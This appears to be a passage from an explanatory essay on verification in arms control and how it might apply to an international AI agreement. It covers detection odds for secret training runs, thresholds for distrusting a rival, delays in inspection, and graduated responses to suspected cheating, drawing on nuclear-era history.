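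The science could settle little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose seismographs left 100 unexplained tremors a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors visited a random sample of the 100 sites and always recognised a test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a test within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 54% |
| 7 | 31% | 84% |

Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But a seismologist could not say whether a 54 per cent chance of exposure would have deterred Khrushchev, or how much an undetected test would have helped him.

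A government can at least state its standard openly. Let L be what it would lose by trusting a rival that has a secret programme, and C what it would lose by abandoning the agreement when the rival has none. It does better to abandon the agreement if the probability of a programme exceeds

C ÷ (C + L)

If trusting a cheat would be ten times as bad as wrecking a sound agreement, an official should trust a state only if the probability that it is cheating is below about 9 per cent. If that probability was 20 per cent before the search, finding nothing can bring it below the limit only if the search had at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a programme that existed. If trusting a cheat would be a hundred times as bad, the search needs a 96 per cent chance. Two officials who weigh these errors differently could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether verification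 was adequate.

According to Daley's summary of Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, politicians used such uncertainty strategically. A state could muffle an underground test by setting it off in a very large cavity, but nobody knew how easily it could dig the cavity, contain the explosion and conceal the work. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed the difficulties and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard of verification followed from the science.

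Panda and McKeon advise governments not to build verification around the worst case, though they accept that this becomes harder as the stakes rise. Governments have often settled for far less than the Americans wanted in 1963. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons these agreements regulate have no oversight.

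Daley thinks AI could make fear of spying and doubts about compliance reinforce each other. Suppose China worries that detailed power readings would reveal how its laboratories work, so it supplies only monthly totals. These totals cannot rule out a small secret run, so American critics demand hourly readings and more visits. China then has more reason to fear spying and offers less. Better AI could help analysts learn more about compliance from the monthly totals, but it would also help them extract more secrets, so China might withhold the totals too.

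Daley proposes to slow the loop by making access filterable, so that it reveals little beyond compliance, and by testing doubts before they can be used for political ends. Both sides would agree in advance which methods of cheating to test, disclose who paid for the work, and have others repeat it. A panel with security clearances could handle the most sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions and their margins of error. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for nuclear tests before governments agreed on a comprehensive ban. Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI.

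The loop is a forecast based on reasoning, and the history of missile inspections suggests one way out of it. The United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time once American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see under the same rule. Critics may likewise ask for less access if their own laboratories have to grant the same access.

### Finding out in time

An accurate verdict may be useless if it comes after the state has trained a model and copied the weights. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in a place where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. The two governments argued for six years before the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the radar never went into service. The United States could wait that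 long because the radar was so slow to build.

Suppose analysts notice the 90-day run on 32,000 H100s in our example after 30 days. The rival takes two weeks to answer their questions, inspectors need ten days to arrive and inspect the site, and leaders take another two weeks to decide what to do. That totals 68 days, leaving 22 to stop the run. With twice as many chips, the run would finish on day 45, the day after the rival's answer arrived. Better training methods would shorten the run further.

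The yearly chance of detection can therefore be misleading. A search with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a programme over a year, and an equal chance each day, has only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a 90-day run before it ends. It has a 25 per cent chance of detecting the run in the first 45 days, when there might still be time to act.

Analysts can gain time by watching for the steps that precede training. A large data centre takes much longer to build and equip than a model takes to train, so chip purchases and new power lines can give months of warning. This helps less if the state diverts an existing commercial data centre, because the chips and power supply are already in place. Daley therefore wants the hardware at declared sites to report throughout a training run, and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious runs.

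Some changes may be too fast even for that. Brundage gives the example of a company that disables an important safety feature because it slows down automated AI research. An agreement can hardly rely on detecting and negotiating over such a change, so it would have to require safeguards that take longer to remove.

### Acting on a suspicion

A government can take steps between trusting its rival and abandoning the agreement. The calculation that determines how probable a violation must be to justify abandoning the agreement also applies to these milder steps. They do little harm if the rival is innocent, so they make sense at much lower probabilities.

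| Step | Cost if the rival is innocent |
|---|---|
| Ask privately for an explanation | Very little, though the question may reveal what the government can see |
| Ask for a quiet visit | Some of the rival's secrets, and some goodwill |
| Search harder and strengthen defences | Money and staff |
| Demand a formal inspection or make a public accusation | Damaged relations, and perhaps an exposed source |
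| Suspend trade or access to markets | Lost business and possible retaliation |
| Suspend some of its own limits | Possibly the whole agreement |

An explanation can settle an innocent anomaly, but the contaminated-meat story shows that a guilty government may have one too, so inspectors need to be able to check it. The IAEA has a formal right to demand special inspections, but Kelley counts only two minor uses of it, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. The agency prefers "transparency visits", which the state can present as voluntary. In February 2004 Kelley and a colleague made one to Syria to investigate an American accusation that the IAEA was helping Syria develop nuclear facilities. They settled the matter with Syria's cooperation, and the United States did not repeat the accusation.

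Quiet visits work best when the state wants to clear its name. But if the agency never uses its stronger powers, it may lose them in practice, because any use would look like an accusation. A treaty on AI could avoid this by giving each side a few inspections a year that need no justification, so a visit would not imply suspicion of a breach.

Strengthening defences is especially useful against a model that breaks into networks. Repairing flaws in the American power grid helps whether the suspected model belongs to China, belongs to criminals or doesn't exist. The government can begin this work when it sees a 5 per cent chance that China has such a model, and it doesn't have to accuse anyone. It has fewer such options if it fears that a secret programme will give its rival a lasting lead in AI research.

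Suspending its own limits is the most dangerous way for a government to respond to suspected cheating. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended that August. A government that wanted to save an AI agreement could suspend less. It might allow itself one training run as large as the one it suspects its rival of, under the usual monitoring, and announce what evidence would persuade it to return to the old limit. The rival could still use this as an excuse to abandon the agreement.

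Daley recommends that the parties decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. The experience with Iraq supports this. According to an account from the Arms Control Association, the Security Council demanded permanent disarmament but lacked matching rewards and punishments, which left inspectors in a confused position.

Even with agreed penalties, states could still dispute the facts that matter most. Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran's uranium, yet the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. A treaty can avoid basing its penalties on such a question by tying them to things inspectors can observe, such as an undeclared cluster of chips or a refusal to open a building within ten days.
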